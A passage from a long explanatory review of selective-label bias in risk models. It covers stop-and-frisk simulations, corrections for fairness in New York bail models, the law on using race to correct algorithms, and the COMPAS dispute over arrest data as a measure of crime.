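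Both alternative labels are in use. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring software often predict whom managers chose, and that some medical models count missing outcomes as zero. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes an example of the first label. In the 1980s, a British medical school had too many applicants to sort by hand, so it built a program from the files of earlier admissions. The people who had made those decisions were apparently biased against women and applicants from immigrant backgrounds, and the program reproduced their bias.

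### The simulation on stop-and-frisk records

Researchers can't set real officers' bias to a chosen level and see how a model changes, so Rambachan and Roth simulated different levels of bias using New York's records of police stops from 2008 to 2013. They kept only stops of Black people and non-Hispanic white people in which the officer had made a search, so they always knew whether the person had contraband.

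They first split these searches at random into two parts. They used one part to fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether a search would find contraband. The model used race, age, gender, build, place, time and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object".

Rambachan and Roth then used the regression to simulate an officer's decisions. They scored everyone in the other part of the data and "undid" the search of anyone who scored below a cut-off, treating that person as if nobody had searched them. They set separate cut-offs for Black and white people, and measured bias as the difference between the cut-offs. They kept half of the searches in every version, but the share that were of Black people ranged from 80% to 95%.

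Finally, they trained the three models on each version of the data without the officers' stated reasons, which stood in for the hidden signs U. As bias increased, the first model placed fewer Black people in the riskier half of its ranking, while the other two placed more there.

This shows that the theorem's prediction can hold in a finite set of real records with an ordinary statistical method. It is weaker evidence about New York's officers, because the simulated officers are designed to follow the theorem's assumptions, ranking people by estimated risk and applying a lower cut-off to Black people. Unlike in the theorem, lowering the cut-off for Black people also raises it for white people, because the total number of searches is fixed. The white people who remain in the data are then riskier, which raises the model's estimates for white people and makes the reversal in the ranking larger.

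### Hiring, lending and models without race

The reversal also occurs in hiring and lending, where bias reduces the amount of data about Black people instead of increasing it, as biased police searches do. Suppose that Black and white applicants for a job have the same qualifications on paper. In each group, a third have a 90% chance of doing the job well, a third have a 60% chance and a third have a 30% chance, and the manager learns each applicant's chance from an interview. The manager hires white applicants whose chance is above 50%, and 75% of them do well. If the manager requires 80% from Black applicants, only the best third get jobs, and 90% of them do well. A model trained on the employees' performance will rate Black applicants above white applicants with the same qualifications. A bank that demands more of Black borrowers creates the same pattern in its repayment records.

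In this example the true average is 60% in both groups, so the manager's bias makes the model's estimate for Black applicants less accurate, whereas the officers' bias made the estimate for Black pedestrians more accurate. Rambachan and Roth therefore treat the size of a model's error separately from whom it favours. They also point out that, conversely, if a manager sets a lower bar for a group as affirmative action, a model trained on the people hired may rate that group lower.

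An employer that cares only about profit may prefer a model that inherits bias to one that reverses it, if past prejudice was severe enough. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compares a model that predicts performance among people hired with one that predicts whom the manager would hire. Jin proves that the first model, which reverses the bias, is more profitable up to a single threshold of prejudice, above which the second, which inherits the bias, is more profitable. The overestimate in the hiring example helps to explain this. A very prejudiced manager hires only exceptional people from the disadvantaged group, so a model trained on them will overrate ordinary applicants from that group.

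*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on selective labels in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit, policing and other fields.

Theorem 1 assumes that race is one of the model's features. Its conclusion still holds if a designer leaves race out but the other features reveal it exactly. If they reveal it only roughly, extra searches of Black people can lower the scores of mostly Black people or mostly white people. Suppose that the only feature is neighbourhood, and that nearly all white people live in the north of a city and nearly all Black people in the south. If biased officers make extra searches of Black people in the south, the hit rate there falls, and so do the scores of most Black people. But if they make the extra searches in the north, the hit rate falls there instead, and most of the people who get lower scores are white.

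In an earlier version of the paper, Rambachan and Roth conclude that letting a model use race may sometimes reduce its discrimination. Mayson said the same about arrests in New Orleans, where interpreting a person's past arrests correctly required knowing their race. The reason is different for searches in New York. When the model uses race, the low hit rate from biased searches lowers the scores of the group that officers searched too readily.

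### A lower score is not always a fair one

The theorem compares more biased officers with less biased ones. It does not show that the resulting model is fair, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on that. They argue only that if a model trained on biased officers' searches is unfair to Black people, one trained on unbiased officers' searches would be even more unfair to them, because it would be harsher on Black people and no different for white people.

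A model can show bias reversal and still overstate Black people's risk. Suppose that in each group a third of people have a risk of 60%, a third 40% and a third 20%, and that officers search white people above 50% and Black people above 30%. The hit rates are 60% for white people and 50% for Black people, but the true average risk is 40% in both groups. A department that uses the model to search everyone whose predicted risk is above 45% will search everyone in both groups, although neither group meets that threshold on the recorded features alone.

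The result also holds only if the records are accurate. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers don't plant evidence on Black people or ignore it on white people, either of which would create label bias. In the first example, the hit rate was 60% for white people and 40% for Black people. If officers let a third of the white people with contraband go without recording it, the recorded hit rate for white people would fall to 40%, and the model would no longer favour Black people.

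Missing records could have a similar effect, because the reversal depends on the data including fruitless searches of Black people. If officers left out 333 of the 600 in the example, the hit rate for Black people would return to 60%. An independent monitor in New York estimated from body-camera footage that the department undercounts stops by about 40% (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025, *Stop and Frisk Around the Country*).

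Even where the reversal occurs, it may not last. Once a department uses the model to choose whom to search, the next set of data depends on the model's scores instead of the officers' impressions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which the decision-maker learns a person's outcome only if the current model's score is high enough. In the first example, the model's 50% cut-off leads the department to search all 1,000 white people. It finds contraband on 40% of them, and a model retrained on those searches gives both groups the same, correct estimate. An estimate that is too low is harder to correct, because the department stops searching the people it applies to and gets no new data about them.

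### Do officers know whom to search?

Bias reversal also requires the officers' private impressions to contain useful information. If everyone with the same recorded features has a 40% risk whatever signs the officer sees, the hit rate is 40% whether officers search half of the group or all of it, so bias cannot lower the first model's estimate. The two other models still inherit the bias. When officers search the whole group instead of half, the estimated chance that someone will be searched rises from 50% to 100%, and the estimated chance that officers will find contraband rises from 20% to 40%.

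Researchers can test this by checking how hit rates change when police search more or fewer people. If officers start with the people who look most suspicious, the hit rate should fall as they search more people.

Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied Texas highway troopers who had stopped drivers for speeding. The troopers searched about 1% of drivers, but some searched almost nobody and others searched 3% or more. At a given place and time, it was more or less chance which trooper a driver met, so the troopers faced similar drivers. Those who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often, so their hit rates were about the same. Among the drivers they considered searching, the troopers apparently could not tell who was more likely to have contraband. A model trained on their searches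 would therefore probably show little bias reversal.

Abrams and Goonetilleke suggest that a city officer on a regular beat has more information about pedestrians than a trooper has about a passing driver. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* (Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, 2023) looked at Chicago and Philadelphia in 2020, when stops and frisks fell sharply during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Hit rates generally rose, as they should if officers first cut the stops they had least reason to make.

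Their own study covers 16 large cities from 2019 to 2023. As frisks became rarer, the share of frisks that found a gun rose in almost every city, but the share that found contraband of any kind, mostly drugs, changed little for pedestrians. American law allows a frisk only if the officer suspects that the person is armed, so officers may not be looking for drugs. The figures are only correlations, and gun ownership also rose during the pandemic. Still, the figures suggest that bias reversal is more likely in a model that predicts guns than in one that predicts any contraband, which is the label Rambachan and Roth used.

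The evidence for New York itself is mixed. The reversal in Rambachan and Roth's simulation suggests that the officers' stated reasons did help to predict contraband. But MacDonald and Fagan (2019), in *Using Shifts in Deployment and Operations to Test for Racial Bias in Police Stops*, found no material change in hit rates, compared with the rest of the city, when the police became more aggressive. In 2007 the department expanded its "impact zones", areas where it sent extra officers, many of them new, and encouraged them to make more stops. In the new zones, the share of stopped people whom officers frisked rose from 54% to 61% for Black people and from 52% to 62% for Hispanic people.

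However, MacDonald and Fagan's comparison is an imperfect test of the theorem. They adjusted for the officers' stated reasons for suspicion to compare similar stops. If officers in impact zones frisked people on weaker grounds, this adjustment could have removed some of the fall in hit rates that the theorem predicts.

### A fairness correction that inherits bias

Kallus and Zhou (2018) used New York's stop-and-frisk records two years before Rambachan and Roth's paper, in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*. They concluded that even a model corrected for fairness can have a "bias in, bias out" property. The correction they studied gives each racial group its own cut-off, so that innocent people in every group are equally likely to be targeted. The designer has to calculate this likelihood from the records, but the only innocent people in them are those the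 police stopped, who may be quite unlike the other innocent people in the city.

An invented example shows how the correction can go wrong. The Black and white groups each have 1,000 innocent people, and the model's risk scores are accurate for all of them. Police stop white people only if their scores are high or medium, but they also stop 200 Black people with low scores.

| Innocent people | White | Black |
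|---|---|---|
| In the city: high, medium and low scores | 100, 100 and 800 | 100, 100 and 800 |
| In the records: high, medium and low scores | 100, 100 and 0 | 100, 100 and 200 |
| Scores that the corrected model targets | High | High and medium |
| Wrongly targeted, in the records | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Wrongly targeted, in the city | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

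If the designer had targeted only people with high scores, the model would have targeted 10% of innocent people in each group across the city. But in the records this looks unfair to white people, because it affects 50% of the innocent white people and only 25% of the innocent Black people. To make the two figures equal, the designer also targets Black people with medium scores. The correction therefore gives white people more benefit of the doubt, as the police had done.

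Kallus and Zhou call the harm that remains after such a correction residual unfairness. To measure it in New York, they trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon and set the cut-offs so that the model targeted 11% of innocent people in every group in the records. They then used census data to estimate the results if police applied the model to the whole city. The estimated share of innocent people targeted stayed at 11% for non-Hispanic white people, but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. A stricter correction, which also equalised the share of people with weapons whom the model missed, narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

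The two papers are compatible because they study different effects of biased decisions. Rambachan and Roth ask how the scores change as officers become more biased, with the same cut-off for everyone. Kallus and Zhou ask whether cut-offs that look fair in biased records are also fair in the city as a whole.

They also make opposite assumptions about what the records contain. Rambachan and Roth's reversal requires officers to act on information that the model lacks. Kallus and Zhou assume that, among people of the same race with the same recorded features, being in the records is unrelated to innocence. The scores are then accurate however biased the officers are, so there is no reversal, and the unfairness comes entirely from the cut-offs. For example, Rambachan and Roth hide the officers' stated reasons for a stop from the final models, whereas Kallus and Zhou include them as features.

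Neither treatment of the stated reasons is ideal. Officers fill in the form after the stop, when they already know what a search found, so the reasons may look more informative than the officers' impressions were at the time. Kallus and Zhou add that some of the reasons, such as "furtive movement", may be proxies for discrimination. The judge in the lawsuit over the programme raised the same concern.

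Kallus and Zhou prove that residual unfairness disappears if police choose people on the basis of race alone, because the innocent people in the records are then typical of their group. Police might, for example, stop a random half of one group and a random tenth of another. How people are selected also affects which group the residual unfairness disadvantages. In a set of credit card records, Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of cardholders with the lowest incomes, and the corrected model disadvantaged younger people over a range of cut-offs. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependant, it disadvantaged older people.

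A designer who knows enough about the whole population can repair the correction by giving more weight to the kinds of people the records underrepresent. Kallus and Zhou knew how many people of each race lived in each New York police precinct, but not how residents the police never stopped would have looked to an officer. They assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, these residents would have given officers the same grounds for suspicion as the people they stopped. That is unlikely if officers chose whom to stop with any care, so the citywide percentages are rough estimates at best.

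## Bail decisions in New York City: correcting for missing outcomes and using race to do it

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides at a short hearing whether to release the defendant until trial. In about 568,000 cases from November 2008 to November 2013, 28% of defendants stayed in jail because the judge refused bail or they could not pay it. The records do not show whether these people would have missed a court date or been arrested again if they had been released.

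Judges decide whom to release based partly on things the records leave out. *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of research on risk tools in court, gives remorse and a gang tattoo as examples. A model trained only on released defendants can therefore underestimate risk, and it can show bias reversal, as with police searches. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi complain that researchers who study how well risk tools predict often give too little attention to how the outcomes came to be recorded.

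The way New York's courts assign judges helps get around this problem. Judges in the five county courthouses take cases on a rotating calendar, so which judge a defendant gets at a given place and time is nearly random. Some judges release many more people than others. Since they all see similar defendants, a lenient judge's records include outcomes for the kind of people a strict judge would have jailed.

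### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this to ask whether a model could decide better than judges whom to jail. They trained it on New York cases from 2008 to 2013, using the charge and criminal history that the judge had on file, but not race or ethnicity. The model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

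To see how the comparison works, suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court, so jailing ten more people prevented four missed appearances. The model starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and selects the ten with the highest scores to jail. Because the lenient judge released those ten, the records show whether they missed court. If seven of them did, the model would have cut the total from 18 to 11 while jailing no more people than the strict judge.

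This test does not require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the model only removes people from the released group. It therefore cannot show what would happen if the model released someone the lenient judge had jailed. To simulate fully replacing the judges, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. This assumes that the judges' private impressions add no information about risk. The assumption is easier to accept because the model outperformed the judges in the comparison of lenient and strict judges, which did not rely on it.

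According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a federal summary of the 2017 draft, the model could have reduced failures to appear by 24.7% and other crime by 11.1% in simulations without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people in jail by 42% with no more failures to appear. Much of the judges' difficulty was with the highest-risk defendants. Judges released about half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, a group that missed court 3.6 times as often as defendants in general.

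Since 2003, New York had given these judges a simple score for each defendant's risk of missing court. Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reports in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The estimate does not show that every judge makes such mistakes.

### Why the model predicted missed court dates

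Kleinberg and colleagues trained the model to predict failure to appear in court. The Bureau of Justice Assistance attributes this choice to New York law, which allowed judges to consider only this risk when deciding on release in non-felony cases.

Using missed court dates as the outcome also avoids much of the label bias in arrest data. Courts record whether defendants turn up, however heavily police patrol their neighbourhoods. A missed date is still an imperfect sign of flight, because people also miss court when they forget the date or cannot leave work, but this error does not depend on whom police decide to arrest.

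The drawback of measuring only failure to appear is that judges may care about other outcomes. A judge who jails a violent man looks mistaken by that measure if the man would certainly have come to court. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term omitted-payoff bias for cases where the model looks better than the judge because the comparison leaves out some of the judge's aims. They therefore checked other outcomes, and the fall in other crime suggests that the model's gains did not come from ignoring danger. But those checks rely on arrests, so they have the label problem that using failure to appear had avoided.

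To reduce racial disparity, the researchers kept the same scores but changed the rule for using them. Under the new rule, Black and Hispanic people could make up no larger a share of those in jail than of all defendants. This rule reduced failures to appear by 23.0%, slightly less than the 24.7% reduction without the limit.

This is a limited form of equality. If police arrest Black people on weak grounds, Black people are overrepresented among the defendants, and the rule does not correct for that. Meeting the rule also does not show whether a Black and a white defendant who would behave the same way have the same chance of release.

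### Defendants who would behave in the same way

The economists Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) compare those defendants in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They say a defendant has misconduct potential if release would lead to a missed court date or a new arrest. Under their definition, an algorithm discriminates against Black defendants if it recommends releasing them less often than white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

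Write w₁ and b₁ for the shares of white and Black defendants with misconduct potential whom the algorithm would release, and w₀ and b₀ for the shares among defendants without it. If m is the share of all defendants who have misconduct potential, then

discrimination = (1 − m) × (w₀ − b₀) + m × (w₁ − b₁).

This is close to requiring equal error rates, averaged over the two kinds of defendant. Every term depends on what people in jail would have done if released, but the calculation needs only a few averages for each race, such as the share of white defendants with misconduct potential, rather than an answer for each person.

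Arnold and colleagues estimate these averages by extrapolating from the lenient judges. Suppose that 28% of released defendants commit misconduct when judges release 70% of defendants, 31% when they release 80%, and 34% when they release 90%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 37%. No judge does that, but some in New York release 85% or more, so the extrapolation is short. The researchers do this separately for each race, using a curve that gives most weight to the more lenient judges.

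The method assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding who goes free. If lenient judges also set easier bail terms, and the prospect of losing bail money makes people come to court, the line would be misleading. Earlier research on New York and elsewhere gives the assumption some support.

In 595,186 New York cases, the researchers estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants had misconduct potential. They then trained a model like Kleinberg and colleagues', without race, ethnicity or gender, and set its cut-off to release 73% of defendants, as the judges had. It recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was still 7.9 points. A simpler model, like the checklists courts use, had a gap of 6.7 points.

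Most of the measured discrimination arises among defendants with misconduct potential, meaning those who would miss court or face a new arrest if released. An estimated 34.6% of white defendants had misconduct potential, and 22.6% both had it and were recommended for release, so the algorithm would release 65% of the white defendants in this group. For Black defendants, the corresponding figures are 43.6% and 21.3%, which give a release rate of 49%. Among defendants without misconduct potential, the published averages imply release rates of roughly 85% for white defendants and 83% for Black defendants, a gap that Arnold and colleagues could not statistically distinguish from zero. The overall gap of 7.9 points is therefore less alarming than it first looks for someone who worries mainly about jailing harmless people.

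Other evidence from New York suggests that leaving race out of a model does not make its errors equal across racial groups. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes a tool, built only for research, that was about equally accurate overall for each racial and ethnic group but more often misclassified Black defendants as high risk.

Judges discriminate by this measure too. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap in New York release rates to unequal treatment of defendants with the same misconduct potential. Judges released about 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants, so unequal treatment accounts for a little under five percentage points. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that replacing the judges with an uncorrected model could have made this kind of inequality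 worse. Kleinberg and colleagues got their more hopeful result by changing the release rule as well as the decision-maker.

Missing outcomes affected the measurement of discrimination less than one might expect. Looking only at released defendants would have lowered the researchers' estimate by 1.2 points.

### Removing the gap from the features

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) show how much each feature contributes to the gap between Black and white defendants' scores, and how to remove that contribution. The method applies to linear models, which add up a weight for each feature, as most courtroom tools do.

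Suppose that, among defendants with the same misconduct potential, 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants have a felony conviction. If the model adds ten points of risk for a conviction, this feature raises the average Black score by 0.08 × 10, or 0.8 of a point, relative to the white score. Write Γ for the racial gap in a feature among people with the same misconduct potential and β for the weight the model gives that feature. The total gap in scores is then

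Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … ,

with one term for each feature. Some terms may be negative, and in principle they could cancel out.

The researchers fitted a conventional model to the released defendants in New York, using 12 features such as age, sex, the type of charge and earlier convictions. All 12 differed between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and nearly all the differences raised Black defendants' scores. Together, the differences added 2.5 percentage points, or about 8%, to those scores.

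To make the correction, the designer subtracts each gap from Black defendants' entries for that feature before fitting the model. In the example, the gap for felony convictions is 0.08, so a Black defendant's conviction counts as 0.92 and a clean record counts as −0.08. Once every feature is adjusted, Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential have the same average on each feature. Any linear model built on the adjusted features therefore also gives them the same average score.

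Controlling for misconduct potential is essential. An older method makes the average of every feature equal for both races. If the groups have different rates of misconduct, this method corrects too much or too little, because some of the difference in features reflects the difference in behaviour.

The designer can also reach a gap of zero by leaving the features as they are and choosing weights whose contributions cancel out, or by subtracting the whole gap from each Black defendant's final score. In New York the three methods were about equally accurate.

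| Model | Gap in average scores at equal misconduct potential | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, fitted to released defendants | 2.5 points | 0.24 |
| Corrected for missing outcomes only | 2.7 points | 12.5% lower |
| Corrected for missing outcomes and racial gaps in features | 0 | 12.1% lower |

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and what the defendant would have done, so lower is better. Arnold and colleagues call the result "a rare 'free lunch'", because the final model is fairer and more accurate than the conventional one.

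The table shows that the model became fairer without losing accuracy only because it combined two changes. All the improvement in accuracy came from correcting for missing outcomes, which did nothing for fairness. Removing the racial gap then made the model very slightly less accurate. A court that had already corrected for missing outcomes would see that small drop with no gain in accuracy to offset it.

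The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers extend the line from the lenient judges. For the model corrected only for missing outcomes, a straight line gives a gap of 2.1 points and a quadratic curve gives 4.2. The correction itself is less sensitive to the method used. When the researchers calculated it from released defendants alone, the remaining gap was only 0.2 to 0.4 of a point. Courts that do not rotate their judges might therefore be able to use a version of the correction, if their data resemble New York's.

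### Equal scores for unequal rates

The corrected model treats people with the same outcome alike, but it fails a different test of fairness. The conventional model gave white defendants an average score of 31% and Black defendants an average of 34%. In the 2021 estimates, which use a slightly larger sample of cases from the same years, the true rates of misconduct were about 35% and 44%. The conventional model therefore understated risk for both groups, and by more for Black defendants.

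These scores were too lenient towards Black defendants by the standard of calibration and too harsh by Arnold and colleagues' standard, and both descriptions are correct. Subtracting 2.5 points from the Black average would leave the two groups' average scores half a point apart, although their estimated rates of misconduct differ by nine points.

Which standard a court should prefer depends partly on why the rates differ. If Black defendants really miss court or offend more often, for whatever social reasons, Mayson would object that the correction gives different scores to people who pose the same risk. If the difference comes from policing, there is little moral reason to calibrate scores to the recorded rates. Arnold and colleagues call misconduct potential "objective", but one of the two outcomes they count as misconduct is a new arrest, which depends partly on policing.

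### When the outcome is itself biased

In the earlier case of unequal policing, police catch half of the Black offenders and a quarter of the white ones. Suppose the label is rearrest, and which offenders police catch is unrelated to their scores. A corrected model then gives an average score of 22% to people whom police would rearrest and 6% to everyone else, regardless of race.

| | Black | White |
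|---|---|---|
| Would offend, and police would rearrest them | 100 | 50 |
| Would offend, but police would not catch them | 100 | 150 |
| Would not offend | 800 | 800 |
| Average score of people with a rearrest | 22% | 22% |
| Average score of people without a rearrest | 6% | 6% |
| Average score of people who would not offend | 4% | 3% |

The last row follows from the others. The 900 Black people without a rearrest include 100 offenders, whose average score is 22%, so the 800 innocent people must average 4% to bring the group's average to 6%. The 950 white people without a rearrest include 150 offenders, so the innocent white people must average 3%. Innocent Black people therefore still get scores a third higher than innocent white people, even though the model passes its test perfectly.

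The correction removes bias from the features and repairs the gaps in the sample, but it assumes the label is accurate. Past policing gave Black defendants longer records, and the correction can detect this only to the extent that those records are longer than the defendants' recorded misconduct would predict. If the same policing also inflates their new arrests, and so their recorded misconduct, part of the excess will look justified.

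Arnold and colleagues also trained separate models for the two kinds of misconduct. The conventional model's gap was 2.4 points for rearrest and 1.1 points for failure to appear. Some of the difference may reflect how common each event is. Still, a court has better reason to trust the correction for missed court dates, because that label does not depend on the police.

### What a model can learn from race

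In Mayson's New Orleans example, three arrests were much weaker evidence of a Black man's conduct than of a white man's. To account for this difference, a model has to use the defendant's race when it makes the prediction.

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), the legal scholar Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie looked for a way to use race without treating individual defendants differently. They were concerned with proxy effects. If a designer leaves race out, any feature more common in one group takes on some of the weight race would have had.

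In this invented example, each group has 1,000 defendants, and a past conviction adds 20 points to the risk of missing court in both groups.

| | No past conviction | Past conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 400, of whom 25% miss court | 600, of whom 45% miss court |
| White defendants | 800, of whom 15% miss court | 200, of whom 35% miss court |
| Score from a model without race | 18% | 42.5% |
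| Score from a model trained with race, which then ignores it | 20% | 40% |

The model without race adds 24 points for a conviction instead of 20. Three-quarters of the people with convictions are Black, so a conviction is partly a proxy for being Black. The extra 4 points come from the difference between the groups, and the model adds them for everyone with a conviction.

Yang and Dobbie's first remedy is to include race in training. The model then assigns 20 points to a conviction and another 10 to being Black. When it scores new defendants, it gives everyone the same value for race, such as the average, so two people with the same record always get the same score. Their second remedy is to train the model only on white defendants and apply it to everyone. Race cannot affect that model's weights because everyone in the training data is white.

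They tested both remedies on New York pretrial data. Nearly all commonly used algorithms had substantial proxy effects that disadvantaged Black defendants, and either remedy would have substantially reduced the number of Black people detained.

Neither remedy corrects for bias in criminal records. In the example, the average score is still 32% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants, because more of the Black defendants have convictions. If biased policing produced those convictions, the scores are biased too. Arnold and colleagues' correction would remove the part of the difference in convictions that does not reflect a difference in misconduct potential.

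Neither remedy solves the New Orleans problem. Once the model ignores race, it can't score the same three arrests differently for Black and white defendants. Training on white defendants would make matters worse. In the earlier invented case, 40% of the white men with three arrests later committed a serious crime, compared with 10% of the Black men, and a model trained on the white men would give both groups a score of 40%. Yang and Dobbie's approach works when a feature means the same thing in both groups but is more common in one of them. When its meaning differs, the designer has to choose between interpreting the record accurately and giving equal records equal scores.

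### The law on using race to correct a model

American constitutional law makes that choice harder, because courts review the correction more strictly than the disparity. Under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, a government that classifies people by race must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling reason. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* in 1976 that a rule that does not mention race but affects the races unequally violates the clause only if somebody intended that result. A court can therefore usually defend a colour-blind tool that gives Black defendants higher scores, but it risks a lawsuit if it uses one that counts a Black man's conviction as 0.92 of a conviction.

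Yang and Dobbie defend their models by arguing that using race to prevent it from affecting anyone's score serves the purpose of the Equal Protection Clause. Hellman similarly argues that the law leaves more room for using race than designers assume. But both articles came out in 2020, before the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* in 2023. That decision made it harder for governments to justify any express use of race.

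Arnold and colleagues say it is unclear whether their corrected models are legal. The version that adjusts each Black defendant's features is the most open to legal challenge. The version that only changes the weights may be easier to defend if it doesn't use race as a feature, because it gives two people with the same record the same score. But the designer still chose those weights with race in mind, and a challenger could object to that.

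Disparate-impact law used to create pressure in the other direction. It forbids some practices that harm a protected group even when nobody intended harm. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a neutral-looking system with such an effect is unlawful unless it serves an important interest and no less discriminatory design is available. Corrections like those tested in New York would help a plaintiff show that such a design was available. Arnold and colleagues therefore saw designers as risking liability whether they ignored race or used it.

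The federal government has since largely withdrawn from one side of that conflict. In April 2025 President Trump announced a policy of ending disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue their employers under the Civil Rights Act. But the main federal disparate-impact rules for police departments and courts were attached to federal funding, and private citizens have been unable to sue under those rules since a Supreme Court decision in 2001. That left enforcement to federal agencies, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own version of the rules. American courts now face little federal pressure to look for a fairer alternative to a colour-blind tool, and they still take a constitutional risk if they use race to correct the tool.

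In Europe, a developer may have trouble even finding out whether a tool is biased, because data protection law puts data about ethnic origin in a specially protected category. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception for high-risk systems, which include many tools for assessing the risk that someone will offend. Providers of these systems may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

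In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission beyond high-risk systems, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The version that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The exception in the 2024 text would let a developer measure the racial gaps in a model's features, as Arnold and colleagues did, but it does not settle whether a court may then give two people with the same record different scores because of their ethnicity.

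## Rearrest data in Broward County: how far arrest misstates crime

The corrections that Arnold and colleagues tested in New York are based on the assumption that the label is accurate. Both sides made the same assumption in the best-known dispute about a risk assessment, which was over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10.

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, concluded in *Machine Bias* (2016) that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Larson, Mattu and colleagues compared each defendant's score with arrests over the following two years, a method they explained in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016).

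| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate: share labelled higher risk, among people without a rearrest | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| False-negative rate: share labelled lower risk, among people with a rearrest | 47.7% | 28.0% |
| Share with a rearrest, among people labelled higher risk | 59% | 63% |

ProPublica based its case on the first two rows. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the third row was the right test and that the scores ranked people about equally well in both groups. Other researchers found that COMPAS was calibrated. Both sets of figures were correct, and a tool usually cannot pass both tests when rearrest rates differ between the groups.

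ProPublica's reporters mistakenly left out people they could not follow for two years, unless police had rearrested them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the error raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It hardly changed the false-positive and false-negative rates, which do not depend on how common rearrest is.

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which errors matter, but both sides' figures have a larger problem because they count an error whenever the score does not match the arrest record. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, find that most research on bias in these tools does the same, in effect treating arrests as an unbiased measure of crime. They add that few researchers have tried to measure how much bias the arrest records cause.

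### Drug arrests and violent arrests

The evidence of label bias is strongest for drug crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but only an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. On those figures, a Black user is nearly three times as likely to be arrested as other users. The comparison is rough because it does not account for how often each person buys drugs or whether they do so where police can see them. Differences in dealing probably do not explain the gap, since Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to sell drugs.

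Many researchers prefer to test risk assessments against arrests for violence. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, call violent arrest "the most unbiased criterion available". Police have less discretion over a robbery than over drug possession. About 60% of robbery victims describe a Black attacker, which also fits the arrest data.

Skeem and Lowenkamp studied about 33,000 people under federal supervision after a conviction, matching each Black person with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offence. Police later arrested 31% of the Black people and 24% of the white people for a new offence, and 9% and 6% for a violent one. Counting only violent arrests did not reduce the relative racial gap. Black people were 1.3 times as likely as white people to be arrested for any new offence, and 1.5 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one.

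A given score on the federal tool they tested corresponded to nearly the same chance of any arrest for Black and white people, but to a slightly lower chance of violent arrest for white people. It is harder to say whether the tool predicts violence itself equally well for both groups. The victim surveys suggest that police catch Black and white offenders about equally often on average, but the rates could still differ greatly in particular places or for particular crimes.

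Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, looked for such differences in about 3.5 million violent crimes known to police in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. They kept only crimes with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. Police often record the offender's race even when they arrest nobody, so the researchers could calculate how often a known crime led to an arrest for each race of offender.

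| | Crimes in the data | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

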